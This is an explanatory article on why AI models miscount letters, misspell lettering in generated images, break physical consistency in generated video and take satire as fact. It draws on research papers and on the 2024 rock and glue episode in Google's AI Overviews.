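# Why AI models fail on satire, physical common sense and spelling

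## Viral failures and what can be inferred from them

A viral failure occurs when an AI model gets an easy task wrong and its output spreads widely because people find the mistake surprising. In 2024, OpenAI's language model GPT-4o miscounted the r's in "strawberry". *LLM The Genius Paradox* (Xu and Ma, 2024) takes this error as its starting point. Sora, OpenAI's video generator, could show a person biting into a cookie that had no bite mark afterwards, an example OpenAI itself gave and Windows Central quoted. Google's search engine, which had just begun to show AI-written summaries, recommended eating rocks, apparently because of an article in the satirical newspaper The Onion, as Fortune (2024) reported.

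People often conclude from such examples that the model understands nothing of what it produces. Whether that is true depends on why the model failed and how often it fails, and one example isn't enough to establish either. Answering both questions requires some knowledge of how these systems work.

### How the models take in and produce data

Before a language model processes any text, a program called a tokeniser cuts the text into tokens, which are often whole words or pieces of words. The dominant method, byte-pair encoding, keeps frequent words intact and breaks rare words into parts. Each token enters the model as a number. GPT-4o's tokeniser has a single entry for "strawberry" with a space before it, so the model receives the word's ten letters as one number. The model uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. The software running the model then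 picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the step. This choice is usually partly random. A setting called temperature controls how random it is, and at temperature 0 the software takes the most probable token.

A vision-language model takes images or video together with text and answers in text. It divides an image into small square patches, commonly 14 or 16 pixels on a side. A 14-by-14 patch contains 588 colour values, three for each pixel, which the model converts into a list of numbers it can process alongside text tokens. Most objects cover several patches, so later stages of the computation have to combine information from those patches.

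Sora works in the other direction, from text to video. It is a diffusion model, which is a generator trained to remove noise from data. *Video generation models as world simulators* (2024), OpenAI's technical report on Sora, describes the method. One network compresses the training videos in space and time. The system then cuts the compressed video into "spacetime patches", each of which covers a small area for a short time. In training, the model receives patches with random noise added, together with information such as a text prompt, and learns to predict the clean originals. To make a new video, the system fills a grid with pure noise, and the model removes the noise over many passes until clean patches remain. A decoder then turns the patches into pixels.

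*Video as the New Language for Real-World Decision Making* (2024) distinguishes video generators that predict patches one after another from those that predict all the frames together over repeated passes. When a system refines all frames together, no step records that a bitten cookie has lost a piece. A bite mark appears if the patterns learned in training make one likely in those patches. OpenAI built no explicit rules about objects into Sora and attributes any consistency in its videos to the scale of training.

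All these models therefore depend on their training distribution, the range of cases they learned from and how often each occurred. Generalisation is correct performance on cases that were not in the training data. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, use addition to explain how it differs from memorisation. A giant table of memorised sums gives the right answer only for the sums it contains, whereas a general procedure for adding also works on new numbers. Both would pass a test made up of memorised sums, so telling them apart requires new sums, especially ones that are out-of-distribution (outside the range of cases covered in training), such as sums of five-digit numbers for a system trained only on two-digit numbers.

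### Four causes of a wrong answer

A model may give a wrong answer because the input never reached it in usable form, because it lacks the knowledge, because it has the knowledge but does not apply it to the question, or because it cannot carry out the output, as when a system can describe a scene correctly but still draws it wrong. An observer cannot tell which of these four causes is responsible from the wrong answer alone, but a tester can try to separate them by changing one thing at a time.

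| Possible cause | Test | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Unusable input | Spell the input out, letter by letter, or enlarge the relevant part of the image | The errors largely disappear |
| Missing knowledge | Ask for the fact directly, in several wordings | The errors persist in every wording |
| Knowledge not applied | Give a hint that points to the relevant fact without stating the answer | The answer becomes correct |
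| Output not carried out | Ask for a description instead of a picture | The description is right and the picture still wrong |

Researchers have run versions of most of these tests, and the results are less clear-cut than the table. Xu and Ma tried the spelling test on GPT-4o and eight open models from 2024. They asked for letter counts in 500 English words, then separated the letters with dashes, spaces or commas, and in another variant forced the tokeniser to split each word into single letters. Accuracy stayed about the same or fell, though it should have risen if tokens had been the only obstacle. Yet GPT-4o solved all the counting tasks in the study when it worked through them step by step before answering, so that model, at least, had access to the information but did not use it when answering directly. However, a model trained on word-sized tokens has had little practice at counting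 across single letters, so giving it letters at test time does not show how a model trained on letters would have done.

Missing knowledge is harder to distinguish from unapplied knowledge, because a model can fail a direct question about something it has stored. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tests for this difference using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, with eight answers collected for each question about them. A question's grade is c / (c + i), where c is the number of correct answers and i the number of incorrect ones. A model "encodes" a fact if its grade exceeds one half on at least one of two prompts that reproduce the original passage up to the point where the answer would come. It "knows" the fact only if its grade also exceeds one half on each of four ordinary questions asked without the passage. Two of these ask in the original direction (where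 did Oasis play their first gig?) and two in reverse (which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club?).

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95 to 98% of the facts but failed to recall 25 to 33% of them without intermediate reasoning. When allowed to reason first, the models recalled 40 to 65% of the facts that they had encoded but could not produce directly. Part of the gap between encoding and recall comes from the definitions, since passing one prompt out of two is easier than passing four out of four. It is harder for the definitions to explain why the models did worse on reverse questions than on direct ones when they had to produce the answer, but no worse when they only had to recognise it among four options. Frequency in training also mattered. The best models' encoding rates for popular and obscure facts differed by only a few percentage points, but their recall rates often differed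 by more than 25. A direct question is thus good evidence that a model has the knowledge if it answers correctly, but only weak evidence that the knowledge is missing if it doesn't.

Millière and Rathkopf describe two mechanisms that may help explain why a model fails to apply an ability it has. The first is too little computation. A model that must answer at once has a fixed amount of processing for the whole problem. Each intermediate token it writes adds more, so the same model can go from wrong to right on the same question when it is allowed to write a longer chain of steps. The second is interference. In small networks trained on modular addition (addition that wraps round, as on a clock face), researchers found that a general procedure had already formed while memorised answers were still causing errors on new sums. A hint could help in either case, by shortening the computation or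 by weakening the competing answer, but it should not contain the answer, because it would then test only whether the model can copy.

Output problems also occur in text. *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026) examined 300 trivia questions that a language model had answered correctly before further training on a specialised subject but got wrong afterwards under strict string matching. In 77.3% of cases, the problem was the form or wordiness of the reply. Putting four worked examples in the prompt recovered 90% of the 300, so most of the apparent forgetting was not a loss of knowledge. Results can also depend on how a model is tested. Hu and Frank, whose work Millière and Rathkopf discuss, compared asking a model which of two sentences was grammatical with checking which sentence it assigned the higher probability. The second method often gave better results because the model did not have to state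 a judgement about grammar.

The description test can mislead for pictures and video because the model that writes the description may not be the one that draws. OpenAI used a GPT language model to expand users' short prompts into long captions before Sora received them. If the language model writes that the cookie now has a bite missing, some part of the product has that information, but the video generator may not.

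### What a single example proves

A screenshot of an AI failure may be fake. In *AI Overviews*, its account of the rock-eating episode, Google confirmed that its search engine had drawn on satire. It also wrote that people had shared a very large number of faked screenshots, including dangerous advice about smoking in pregnancy that the search engine had never given. Google had an obvious interest in saying so. It suggested that readers run the searches themselves, which is sensible but can only confirm an error. If the error doesn't reappear, Google may have fixed it, or the search engine may have given a different answer by chance.

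A genuine screenshot shows that an error is possible. It does not show how often the error occurs. Suppose a model gets a question wrong 1 time in 20, and 50 people each try it once. The probability that all 50 receive a correct answer is 0.95 multiplied by itself 50 times, or about 8%, so the probability of at least one error is

1 − 0.95^50 ≈ 0.92.

If 50 people each ask a question of a model that is right 95% of the time, there is a 92% chance that at least one of them gets a wrong answer to post. With 5,000 people, the chance exceeds 99% even if the model errs only once in a thousand tries. People who get correct answers have no reason to post them. Once a failure has spread, the sample becomes even more skewed because users start looking for other failures. Google noted a run of nonsensical searches that seemed designed to produce errors.

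The reverse mistake is to post one correct answer as a refutation of a reported failure. Sora's makers reported both success and failure in the same document. They wrote that a man could eat a burger and leave bite marks, but also that eating did "not always yield correct changes in object state". A person who saw only one of those videos would have confidently expected the same result in the other, and been wrong. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) takes a general rule from the study of human cognition, that passing one test does not establish a capacity and failing one does not disprove it.

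The remedy is to ask many times, more often than intuition suggests. One error in 20 tries is compatible with a true error rate from about 0.1% to 25%, at the usual 95% level of confidence. Five errors in 100 tries narrow the range to roughly 2% to 11%. Repeating each question also matters, because asking many questions once each cannot distinguish a model that always fails on the same 5% of questions from one that fails on every question 5% of the time. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) had GPT-5 write test cases for 43 software requirements in three separate runs. The overall success rate was close to 96% in every run, which hid changes in the number of valid test cases for 10 of the requirements. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) tested 26 small and medium-sized models and found that the small ones answered only about 50 to 80% of multiple-choice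 questions consistently.

Setting the temperature to 0 does not guarantee the same answer every time. In a 2025 study summarised in *PromptResponse* (2026), Atil and colleagues ran five models on eight tasks under settings meant to give identical results, and accuracy still varied by up to 15% between runs. Small numerical differences in the hardware are one source of this variation. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured their effect on token probabilities and found it negligible when a probability was near 0 or 1 and considerable between 0.2 and 0.8. A screenshot is therefore least informative when the model is close to undecided. The date of a screenshot also matters, because companies change models without renaming them. Chen and colleagues, also cited in *PromptResponse*, found that GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51% between March and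 June 2023.

Even a well-measured error rate needs a human baseline, the score people get on the same test under the same conditions, so that readers don't have to assume how well people would do. GPT-4o counted letters correctly for 82.4% of Xu and Ma's words and scored 85.0% on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions. The comparison is striking because most readers assume that people would score close to 100% on the letters. That is probably true for "strawberry", but less obviously true for a long, rare word seen at a glance.

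Comparisons go wrong when people and models are not tested under the same conditions. Lakretz and colleagues found that people were better than language models at matching verbs to subjects in deeply nested sentences, but only the people had received instructions, training and feedback. When Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better, as Millière and Rathkopf recount. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI models in chemistry and biology, accordingly calls for the number of human participants, their qualifications and recruitment, the testing conditions, and any important difference from the test the AI took. Reports of viral failures almost never include any of this information.

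### Fundamental failures and narrower ones

Research on these errors often starts, as public discussion does, with a simple question that a model gets wrong, then uses larger tests to check whether the failure is general. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) surveys the results for language and vision-language models and distinguishes three kinds of failure. Fundamental failures are intrinsic to how the models are built or trained, so they turn up across many different tasks. Application-specific limitations belong to particular domains where people expected competence, such as working out what another person believes. Robustness failures occur when a model seems to perform adequately until someone rewords the question or reorders the options.

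If a viral failure is fundamental, it should reappear in other tasks that rely on the same mechanism, and correcting the one famous question should do little to fix it. Song and colleagues classify failures in both counting and physical common sense as fundamental. They trace counting errors mainly to architecture and representation, with tokenisation among the causes, and physical errors to models' lack of direct experience of the physical world.

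The classification is better supported as a description of how widely the errors occur than as an account of their causes. Counting errors have persisted. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025), from researchers at Google DeepMind, still listed counting characters among the simple problems that confuse the most advanced models. But the experiments by Xu and Ma are evidence against tokenisation as the sole explanation, since GPT-4o got their tasks right when given room to reason, without a new architecture. Song and colleagues say that the analysis of root causes is incomplete for physical common sense in images and three-dimensional settings. Most of the studies they collect tested models from 2025 or earlier, so "fundamental" is best read as a hypothesis about a generation of models, which results from later models can refute.

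## Spelling: letters in text and lettering in pictures

In August 2024, people were sharing screenshots of chatbots that had found only two r's in "strawberry", which has three. *AIs on Rs in "strawberry"* (2024), a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, collected several of them. In one exchange, published by Inc. magazine, a journalist spelled the word out for ChatGPT and counted three r's along the way, but ChatGPT still answered that there were two. Yet a reader of the blog reported a correct answer for "raspberry", which also has three. An explanation therefore has to cover both why models miscount letters and why they often count them correctly.

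### How letters disappear into tokens

GPT-4's tokeniser splits "strawberry" into "str", "aw" and "berry". The model receives these pieces as the numbers 496, 675 and 15717, according to Liang's *Why ChatGPT Can't Count How Many Rs in Strawberry* (2024). GPT-4o's newer tokeniser gives the whole word, with its leading space, the single number 101830. OpenAI's *How to count tokens with Tiktoken* notes that the company's tokenisers differ in how they split words and group spaces. Many tokens include a leading space because most words in running text follow one. In GPT-2's tokeniser, for example, "The" is 464 and " the" is 262, according to the programmer Simon Willison.

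The model looks up each number in a table to get a list of learned values, called an embedding. Training adjusts these values to help predict text, but no step copies the letters into them. The model is in a similar position to a person who hears the word "strawberry" and has to remember how to spell it. To count the r's correctly, GPT-4 must have stored the fact that "str" has one r and "berry" has two, and must then add them. GPT-4o must have stored the equivalent fact about token 101830.

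Different tokens can also represent the same word. In *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling*, Rabe, Clymo and Dong (2026) counted 22 distinct tokens in the way GPT-4's tokeniser splits variants of "strawberry" with different capitals, spaces and punctuation. After an opening bracket, for example, the first token is "(str", which has its own number and embedding. "Apple" has 11 entries in the same vocabulary. The model has to learn the spelling of each entry, or learn that the entries belong together.

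### How a model learns spelling from text

Despite this, language models learn a good deal about spelling. *What do tokens know about their characters* (2022) looked for information about individual letters in the embeddings of several models. It found this information for frequent and rare tokens, long and short ones, and letters in any position. The paper suggests two ways models could learn it.

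A model may learn some spelling because tokenisers split related strings differently. A bracket, a capital or a typing error can cause "strawberry" to appear whole in one sentence and in smaller pieces, some of them single letters, in another. The model can infer from the similar surrounding text that the pieces and the whole are the same word. It may also learn from the connection between spelling, grammar and meaning. English words that end in "ly" are often adverbs, so a model that has learned which tokens behave like adverbs has a clue to their last two letters.

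*How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?* (2026) separates these sources by comparing models trained in the usual way with models trained on altered text and with different tokenisers. In *StochasTok*, Sims, Foster and colleagues (2026) make practical use of the first source by splitting the same text in several different ways during training, so that each word appears in many combinations of pieces. An earlier workshop version reports that models trained this way capture much more detail about spelling.

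In *Spelling-out is not Straightforward*, Hiraoka and Inui (2025) found that the models they studied could spell out tokens accurately, even though the embeddings contain little information about letters after the first. The middle and later layers of the network reconstruct the remaining letters. A model may therefore be able to spell a word when asked but not have the spelling available at the point where it needs to count the letters.

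### Why the ability comes late in training

In *The Strawberry Problem*, Cosma, Rușeți and colleagues (2025) studied how models learn letters by using artificial words. They generated vocabularies of 256 to 32,768 words, each made up of random strings of the same length (four, six or eight characters). They then trained small models on 19 tasks, using sentences of 16 such words. Seven tasks only required moving, replacing or deleting whole words. The other 12 required knowledge of letters, such as deleting every r, reversing each word or putting every third letter in capitals. Despite the paper's title, no task involved counting.

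Accuracy on the letter tasks stayed close to zero for a long stretch of training and then rose abruptly. The rise came later when the vocabulary was larger or the words were longer. Tasks with whole words were easier to learn and depended less on vocabulary size.

Cosma and colleagues also built a version of the model with a small extra network that processes the letters of each token and passes the result to the main network. The table gives the training step at which models began to succeed at the letter tasks with four-character words.

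| Vocabulary | Main network (parameters) | Tokens only | With letters added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | 10 million | not within 750,000 | 77,000 |
| 8,192 | 45 million | 180,000 | 53,000 |
| 8,192 | 150 million | 81,000 | 20,000 |
| 16,384 | 10 million | not within 750,000 | 110,000 |
| 16,384 | 45 million | 260,000 | 53,000 |
| 16,384 | 150 million | 110,000 | 45,000 |

Their explanation for the delay starts from what people write down. Hardly anyone mentions that "strawberry" contains an r, because readers can see it. Text therefore contains few direct statements about spelling, just as it contains few statements of obvious facts about everyday life. Cosma and colleagues express this as low mutual information between C, the letters of a word, and X, the text around it:

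I(X; C) = E[log (p(x, c) / (p(x) p(c)))]

This quantity is zero if knowing the surrounding text never changes the probability of a spelling. They argue that it is close to zero for a model trained on tokens. That can't be literally true, because language models work by using the surrounding text to predict a word, and the word determines its letters. But ordinary text rarely shows which letters a token's number stands for, and the rest of the argument depends only on this weaker claim.

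To explain why the ability appears suddenly, the researchers use a percolation model, which describes how a network becomes connected as links are added. The network has tokens in one column and letters in another, with a line for every token-letter link that the language model has learned. At first, the lines form many small, separate groups. Past a critical number of lines, the groups join up and, according to the theory, the language model begins to generalise. This threshold is proportional to √(V × K), where V is the number of words in the vocabulary and K is the number of letters in each word.

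Under the formula, doubling the vocabulary should delay the ability by a factor of √2, or about 1.41. The table shows delays close to this in the models without added letters, at 260,000 / 180,000 ≈ 1.44 for the 45-million-parameter network and 110,000 / 81,000 ≈ 1.36 for the largest one. However, the formula has no term for model size, and the largest network needed less than half as many steps as the 45-million-parameter one. With added letters, the largest model took 45,000 steps instead of 20,000 when the vocabulary doubled, although the paper describes the improved model as effectively independent of vocabulary size.

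The experiment is better evidence of the shape of the learning curve than of how long a commercial model would need. Its artificial vocabularies use random strings, which have no grammar or meaning. This removes one of the clues that real spelling offers, and in that respect makes the task harder than it is with real text. But when Cosma and colleagues trained on Wikipedia sentences with the tokenisers of GPT-2 and Llama 2, the model without added letters did not learn the letters at all during the run. Both results come from networks far smaller than those behind chatbots.

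### Testing the popular explanations

Xu and Ma tested models that had finished training. In addition to letter counts, they asked whether a word contained a given string, how long it was and how many distinct letters it had. GPT-4o did better on these three tasks than on letter counts, scoring 87.4% to 92.0%. The eight open models scored 27.2% to 60.8% on letter counts. On the question about strings, two of the open models scored within a point of the 50% expected from guessing.

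They then tested three popular explanations. For tokenisation, they used the test described in the previous section, in which neither putting separators between the letters nor forcing single-letter tokens raised accuracy.

Another explanation is that models have had too little training on text written as single letters. Xu and Ma tested this by presenting film reviews and tweets letter by letter and having models judge their sentiment, a task the models already did well. Accuracy fell only slightly and stayed far above chance. They concluded that the models could handle letters and that a lack of such training was not the cause.

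This conclusion goes further than the experiment supports. A model judging a review presented as single letters has to get from letters to words, whereas counting the r's in token 101830 requires it to get from a word to its letters. A model may be able to do the first but not the second, just as many people can read a word that they would misspell. The test shows that the models recognise letters, but not how much they have learned about the letters inside their tokens.

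The remaining explanation is a limit in the models' architecture. Yehudai and colleagues had proved that the size of a model's embeddings limits its ability to count, and found that Gemini made more mistakes as the number of distinct letters rose. Xu and Ma gave GPT-4o and Llama 3 sets of 500 words that varied in either length or number of distinct letters, with the other held fixed. The number of distinct letters made no clear difference, but accuracy fell once words reached about ten letters, the length of "strawberry". This is evidence against the architectural limit as the cause of these particular errors, but it doesn't contradict the proof, which concerns what a network of a given size can do in principle.

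Cosma and colleagues blame tokenisation for the failures, and Xu and Ma reject that explanation. They disagree partly because Cosma and colleagues measured how long a model takes to acquire the letters, whereas Xu and Ma measured what finished models could do with them. GPT-4o counted letters almost perfectly when it reasoned first, so it had acquired the spellings, as one would expect of a very large model if the ability comes late. The two teams still disagree about whether a model would answer better if it had received the letters from the start.

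Rabe and colleagues trained two models from scratch on the same text in the same order, each with 764 million parameters, not counting embeddings. In one model, they combined each token's embedding with information about its spelling, consisting of the token's first 16 bytes (one byte per letter in ordinary English) and the position of each byte. They then gave both models three worked examples and asked them about words of four to ten letters.

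| Task | Questions | Ordinary embeddings | With spelling added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count a letter | 2,450 | 12.6% | 27.4% |
| Name the letter at a position | 2,450 | 10.3% | 16.2% |
| Reverse the word | 100 | 0% | 0% |

Adding the spelling more than doubled accuracy at counting, so hiding the letters does hurt accuracy. But the improved model still got nearly three quarters of the counts wrong, and when asked to reverse a word, it wrote the word forwards. A model needs both access to the letters and the ability to carry out the procedure the question calls for. Both models were also weak at almost everything else, solving between 1% and 2% of a set of school mathematics problems, so a larger model might make better use of the added letters.

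In *CharBench* (2025), a much larger comparison of existing models, Uzan and Pinter found that the effect of tokenisation depends on the question. They tested seven models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, on 175,000 strings of four to ten characters. The viral question, how many times a given letter appears, was the easiest of their four tasks. GPT-4o answered it correctly 89.5% of the time, but located a letter's first occurrence in only 64.7% of cases and its last in 63.1%. The averages for all seven models were 77.3% for counting, 43.6% for the first occurrence and 32.4% for the last.

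For letter counts, the number of tokens in a word hardly mattered. Its average correlation with a correct answer was −0.05, compared with −0.21 for the length of the word and −0.31 for the true count, so models did worse when there was more to count. For letter positions, the length of the token containing the letter mattered more, but its correlation of about −0.25 for GPT-4o accounts for only about 6% of the variation. All seven models used byte-pair encoding, so the study compares one way of splitting a word with another and can't show what a model would do without tokens.

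The experiments suggest that tokenisation plays a smaller role than popular accounts claim. It makes spelling slow to learn and a letter's position harder to recover. Once a large model has learned to spell, many of its remaining counting errors occur because it answers before working through the letters.

### Training a model to count letters

If a model already has most of the spellings, a little extra training might be enough to make it use them. Conde, Martínez and colleagues (2025) tried this with GPT-4o in *Can ChatGPT Learn to Count Letters?* They fine-tuned the model (trained it further on a small set of examples) to count the *r*'s in 7,790 English words, then tested it on 7,790 other words. They did the same for *a* and *m*. The table gives the percentage of wrong answers.

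| Model | Counting r | Counting a | Counting m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-4o | 15.25 | 12.98 | 11.77 |
| Fine-tuned on r | 0.74 | 12.61 | 1.60 |
| Fine-tuned on a | 8.42 | 0.44 | 4.85 |
| Fine-tuned on m | 5.28 | 13.00 | 0.55 |

Conde and colleagues suggest that the model learned how many r's each token contains. That may explain part of the gain on r, but not the gain on m. The examples contained no counts of m, yet errors on m fell from 11.77% to 1.60%. The model must already have had usable information about m's, and practice with r's made it more likely to apply that information. A person who had learned to count one letter could count any other, but the model's improvement did not extend to a, and the study does not establish why.

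Xu and Ma found a sharper limit when they fine-tuned Llama 3. Training it on letter counts raised its accuracy on that task from 34.6% to 70.4%, but lowered its accuracy at counting the distinct letters in a word from 57.8% to 35.0% and at giving the word's length from 74.6% to 64.4%. Training it on distinct letters raised accuracy on that task to 87.2% but lowered accuracy on word length to 39.4%. Fine-tuning also lowered most of the model's scores on general tests. In these two studies, training on some letters improved accuracy on others, but mostly did not improve accuracy on other kinds of questions about letters. A model corrected for "strawberry" might therefore still fail on a closely related question.

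### Writing out the letters and running code

Asking the model to write out the letters ("s, t, r, a" and so on) works better because tokenisers have entries for single letters, so each letter goes back into the model as a separate token. The model first retrieves the spelling, which large models do well, and then counts those tokens. It can also keep a running total, writing "1" beside the first r and "2" beside the second, so it doesn't have to produce the whole answer in a single prediction.

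Xu and Ma compared four methods of getting models to reason before answering, and all of them helped considerably. The most consistent method was to sample several chains of reasoning and take the most common answer. Rewording the question, whether by hand or with Anthropic's prompt-improvement tool, did not help. This suggests that the models understood the question but had trouble working out the answer. OpenAI's o1-preview, a model released in September 2024 that reasons at length before it replies, answered the strawberry question correctly in Liang's test.

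A language model can miscount a word's letters even when they are spelled out in the conversation. *State Stream Transformer (SST)* (2025) reproduces an answer in which a model wrote out S-T-R-A-W-B-E-R-R-Y, said it could find one R, and then concluded that there were two. This is a single transcript from a preprint, but it resembles the exchange in Inc. magazine, where the letters were also in the conversation. In both cases, the model may have answered "two" despite the letters because that had become the probable answer to a familiar question, though neither example is enough to establish this.

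Running code avoids the problem in another way. In the programming language Python, the instruction

"strawberry".count("r")

returns 3. To write it, the model only has to copy the word. Software then converts the tokens back into text, and Python counts the actual letters, so the model never needs to know how the word is spelled. The instruction does have to be right, since "Strawberry".count("R") returns 0 because Python distinguishes capitals from small letters. In Xu and Ma's tests, models that specialised in programming solved the counting tasks when told to write Python, but still failed when they could answer however they liked. Having the skill was not enough to make them use it.

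Smaller models often fail at spelling tasks even when they write code to solve them. *StringLLM* (2024) tested three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on writing programs to process strings of characters. Gemma 2 got 55.3% right on multilingual text but 14.5% on random strings. After fine-tuning, its scores rose to 82.5% and 68.5%. The other two models, from Mistral and Meta, also improved substantially. With code, a model doesn't need to remember spellings, but it still has to copy the string exactly and write a program that performs the requested task.

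Nearly all the error rates above come from models released in 2023 and 2024 or from small models that researchers trained themselves, and none of these studies retested the frontier models of 2026. Rabe and colleagues reported in January 2026 that many models had improved on the original strawberry question but that small variants still produced errors in recent ones. They gave examples but no error rate. In *SubTokenTest*, Hou, Hu and Zhang also describe letter counting as a continuing weakness despite better reasoning. They note that the same ability matters for practical work, such as following a map or reading a table drawn in text characters. Narrower tests include CUTE, which covers spelling and edits to individual letters, and a suite of 15 tasks on characters and words. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) reviews this work and describes the mechanisms behind such failures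 as still poorly understood.

### Misspelt lettering in generated images

Image generators also make spelling errors, such as drawing a shop sign or a poster with the wrong letters. When someone asks for a sign reading "Fresh Bread", a language model called a text encoder converts the tokens of the request into embeddings, which the image generator has to turn into a particular series of letter shapes. If the text encoder has not preserved the spelling in the embeddings, the generator has to get it from somewhere else.

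*Character-Aware Models Improve Visual Text Rendering* (Liu, Garrette and colleagues, 2022) investigated how much this mattered. The text encoders in Stable Diffusion, DALL-E 2, Imagen and the other leading generators of the time received no direct information about letters. Liu and colleagues first tested such encoders without pictures, using a test called WikiSpell. It gives a model a word from Wiktionary and asks for the same word with spaces between its letters. They compared T5, the encoder family used in Imagen, with ByT5, which reads text byte by byte, and PaLM, a much larger token-based language model. The T5 and ByT5 encoders stayed unchanged while the rest of each model trained on spelling other words. PaLM received only 20 examples in its prompt.

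| Model | Parameters | Most common 1% of words | Rarest 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5, smallest tested | 250 million | 14% | 29% |
| T5, largest | 11 billion | 66% | 65% |
| ByT5, smallest tested | 300 million | 97% | 97% |
| PaLM, smallest tested | 8 billion | 84% | 69% |
| PaLM, largest | 540 billion | 100% | 99% |

The largest PaLM model, which is token-based, learned to spell English almost perfectly from text. Liu and colleagues found this ability only in models with more than 100 billion parameters, which they considered too large for most image generators. ByT5 spelled nearly as well with a tiny fraction of the parameters because it didn't have to infer the letters from tokens.

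Surprisingly, the smallest T5 did worse on common words than on rare ones. This is because T5's tokeniser keeps 87% of the most common words as single tokens, but breaks rarer words into pieces that also occur in other words. Training on the spelling of some words teaches a model about the pieces they share with others, but nothing about a single-token word that is not among the examples. When Liu and colleagues trained the largest T5 in full, encoder included, its accuracy rose from 65% to 90% on the rarest words, but only from 66% to 68% on the most common ones. Where GPT-4o improved on an unseen single-token word in Conde and colleagues' experiment, it must have been using a spelling that it had already learned.

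Liu and colleagues then trained five image generators on the same collection of captioned images. Two used T5 encoders, two used ByT5, and the fifth combined the 4.6-billion-parameter T5 encoder with a small ByT5 encoder of 220 million parameters. In the main test, they took 100 words from each of five frequency groups and asked each model for four images of a sign with each word written on it, for a total of 2,000 images per model. Text-recognition software checked the spelling, ignoring capitalization.

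The generators with access to letters were more accurate, and on rare words they beat competing systems by more than 30 percentage points despite training on far fewer examples. Comparing only T5 and ByT5 would not show that access to letters caused the improvement, because ByT5 had also trained on more than 100 languages and its largest encoder was about twice the size of T5's. The combined model is a better test, since it kept the original encoder and increased its size by only 4.8%. It also followed prompts that did not ask for lettering more closely than the generators that relied on ByT5 alone.

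Image generators could also learn spelling from the images in their training data. In a random sample of 100, about 71% contained text, and in about 60% the text corresponded to the caption. A generator could learn what "stop" looks like from photographs of road signs. But it would have to learn each token separately, and only from images containing that token, so Liu and colleagues thought this an inefficient way to learn spelling. This may also explain why rare words were a particular weakness in pictures, even though T5 had trouble with common words in text. Common words appear on many signs, so the generator has other chances to learn their shapes.

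Liu and colleagues worked with a graphic designer on 175 more varied prompts, some for a single letter and others for a whole sentence. The generators of the time misspelled, dropped and repeated words, and made these errors more often as the text grew longer. Some images also had misshapen letters, such as the double f in "coffee". Even a system that has the right letters in the right order can draw them badly or lose its place in a sentence.

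Results for other languages come only from the text test. The largest PaLM model, trained mainly on English, spelled 99% of English words but only 89% of Arabic and 63% of Thai words. The largest multilingual T5 encoder reached 60% on Thai, compared with 99% for ByT5. In Chinese, WikiSpell treats each character as one letter, so a model can pass by separating the characters without any information about the strokes inside them. An image generator has to draw those strokes, which text in bytes does not describe either.

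All these figures describe generators and encoders from 2022, so they can't serve as error rates for current products, but the test design is still useful. Testing a newer generator on common and rare words of the same length, in short and long texts and in several scripts, would show where it still fails. The kind of mistake would also help identify the cause. Well-formed letters in the wrong order suggest that the generator never received the spelling, while malformed letters in the right order suggest that it received the spelling but drew the letters badly.

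## Satire: telling what a source means from what it says

Satire is a statement whose literal content the author does not assert, made to mock or criticise something, with the expectation that readers will see through it. Anyone can count the r's in "strawberry" by looking at the word, but looking at a sentence doesn't settle whether its author meant it, because a lie, an error or a plain joke can use the same words as satire.

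| | Does the author believe the claim? | Does the author want readers to believe it? | Does it mock a target? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satire | No | No | Yes |
| Lie | No | Yes | Not usually |
| Error | Yes | Yes | Not usually |
| Plain joke | No | No | Not necessarily |

"Doctors recommend a daily helping of gravel" could belong in any of these rows. To choose one, a reader needs evidence about the author as well as the claim.

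The publisher is the quickest clue to satire, since people who know The Onion take its articles as jokes from the headline on. Style also helps, because satirical news reports something ridiculous in the solemn manner of real news. A reader can also ask whether the claim could be true. Knowing what the author is mocking helps too, since a parody of official dietary advice is easier to spot for someone who has read the real advice.

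Language models have particular trouble with jokes that depend on knowledge of their target. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* (2025) found that models explained traditional puns better than highly rated jokes from Reddit. Topical jokes rely on people and events that the text doesn't describe, and a model that can't identify the reference may invent an explanation. Larger models had less trouble with these jokes than smaller ones, possibly because they store more facts that are rarely mentioned.

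The clues can also conflict. Some true news sounds absurd, some satire sounds plausible, and a copied article may no longer carry its publisher's name.

### The rock and glue answers of May 2024

In May 2024, Google extended AI Overviews, the written summaries in its search results, to everyone in the United States. Google's ranking software first selects pages from its index, and a customised language model then draws on those pages to write an answer that links to them. Google built the feature to show only information that top-ranked pages support.

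According to Google, practically nobody had asked "How many rocks should I eat?" before screenshots of the rock answer spread. Few web pages discussed the question seriously, but a geological software company had republished a satirical article about it on its website. The search system found that page, and the overview repeated the joke as advice and linked to the page as its source. Google did not name the original publisher, but Willison (2024), in *Some goofy results from ‘AI Overviews’ in Google Search*, blamed articles from The Onion and jokes from Reddit.

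Another overview recommended glue to make cheese stick to pizza. Google attributed this kind of answer to sarcastic or trolling posts on discussion forums. According to MediaPost's *Google Blames 'Data Voids' For Nonsensical Search Results*, some of the strange advice came from spoof comments written about ten years earlier.

Liz Reid, Google's head of search, attributed the rock answer to a "data void", a subject on which the web has little good material. This convincingly explains why the search system chose that page, since a joke can rank first when it has no serious competitors. It doesn't explain why the overview presented the joke as fact, when a person who found the same page would probably have recognized it as a joke.

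The republishing may partly explain that. On The Onion's site, the publisher's name would have marked the article as satire, whereas a geological company looks like a good authority on rocks. Google did not report whether the copy credited The Onion. But the claim was absurd even without a credit, and a reader who knew that rocks are not food had enough information to reject it, so the system also failed to interpret the text itself.

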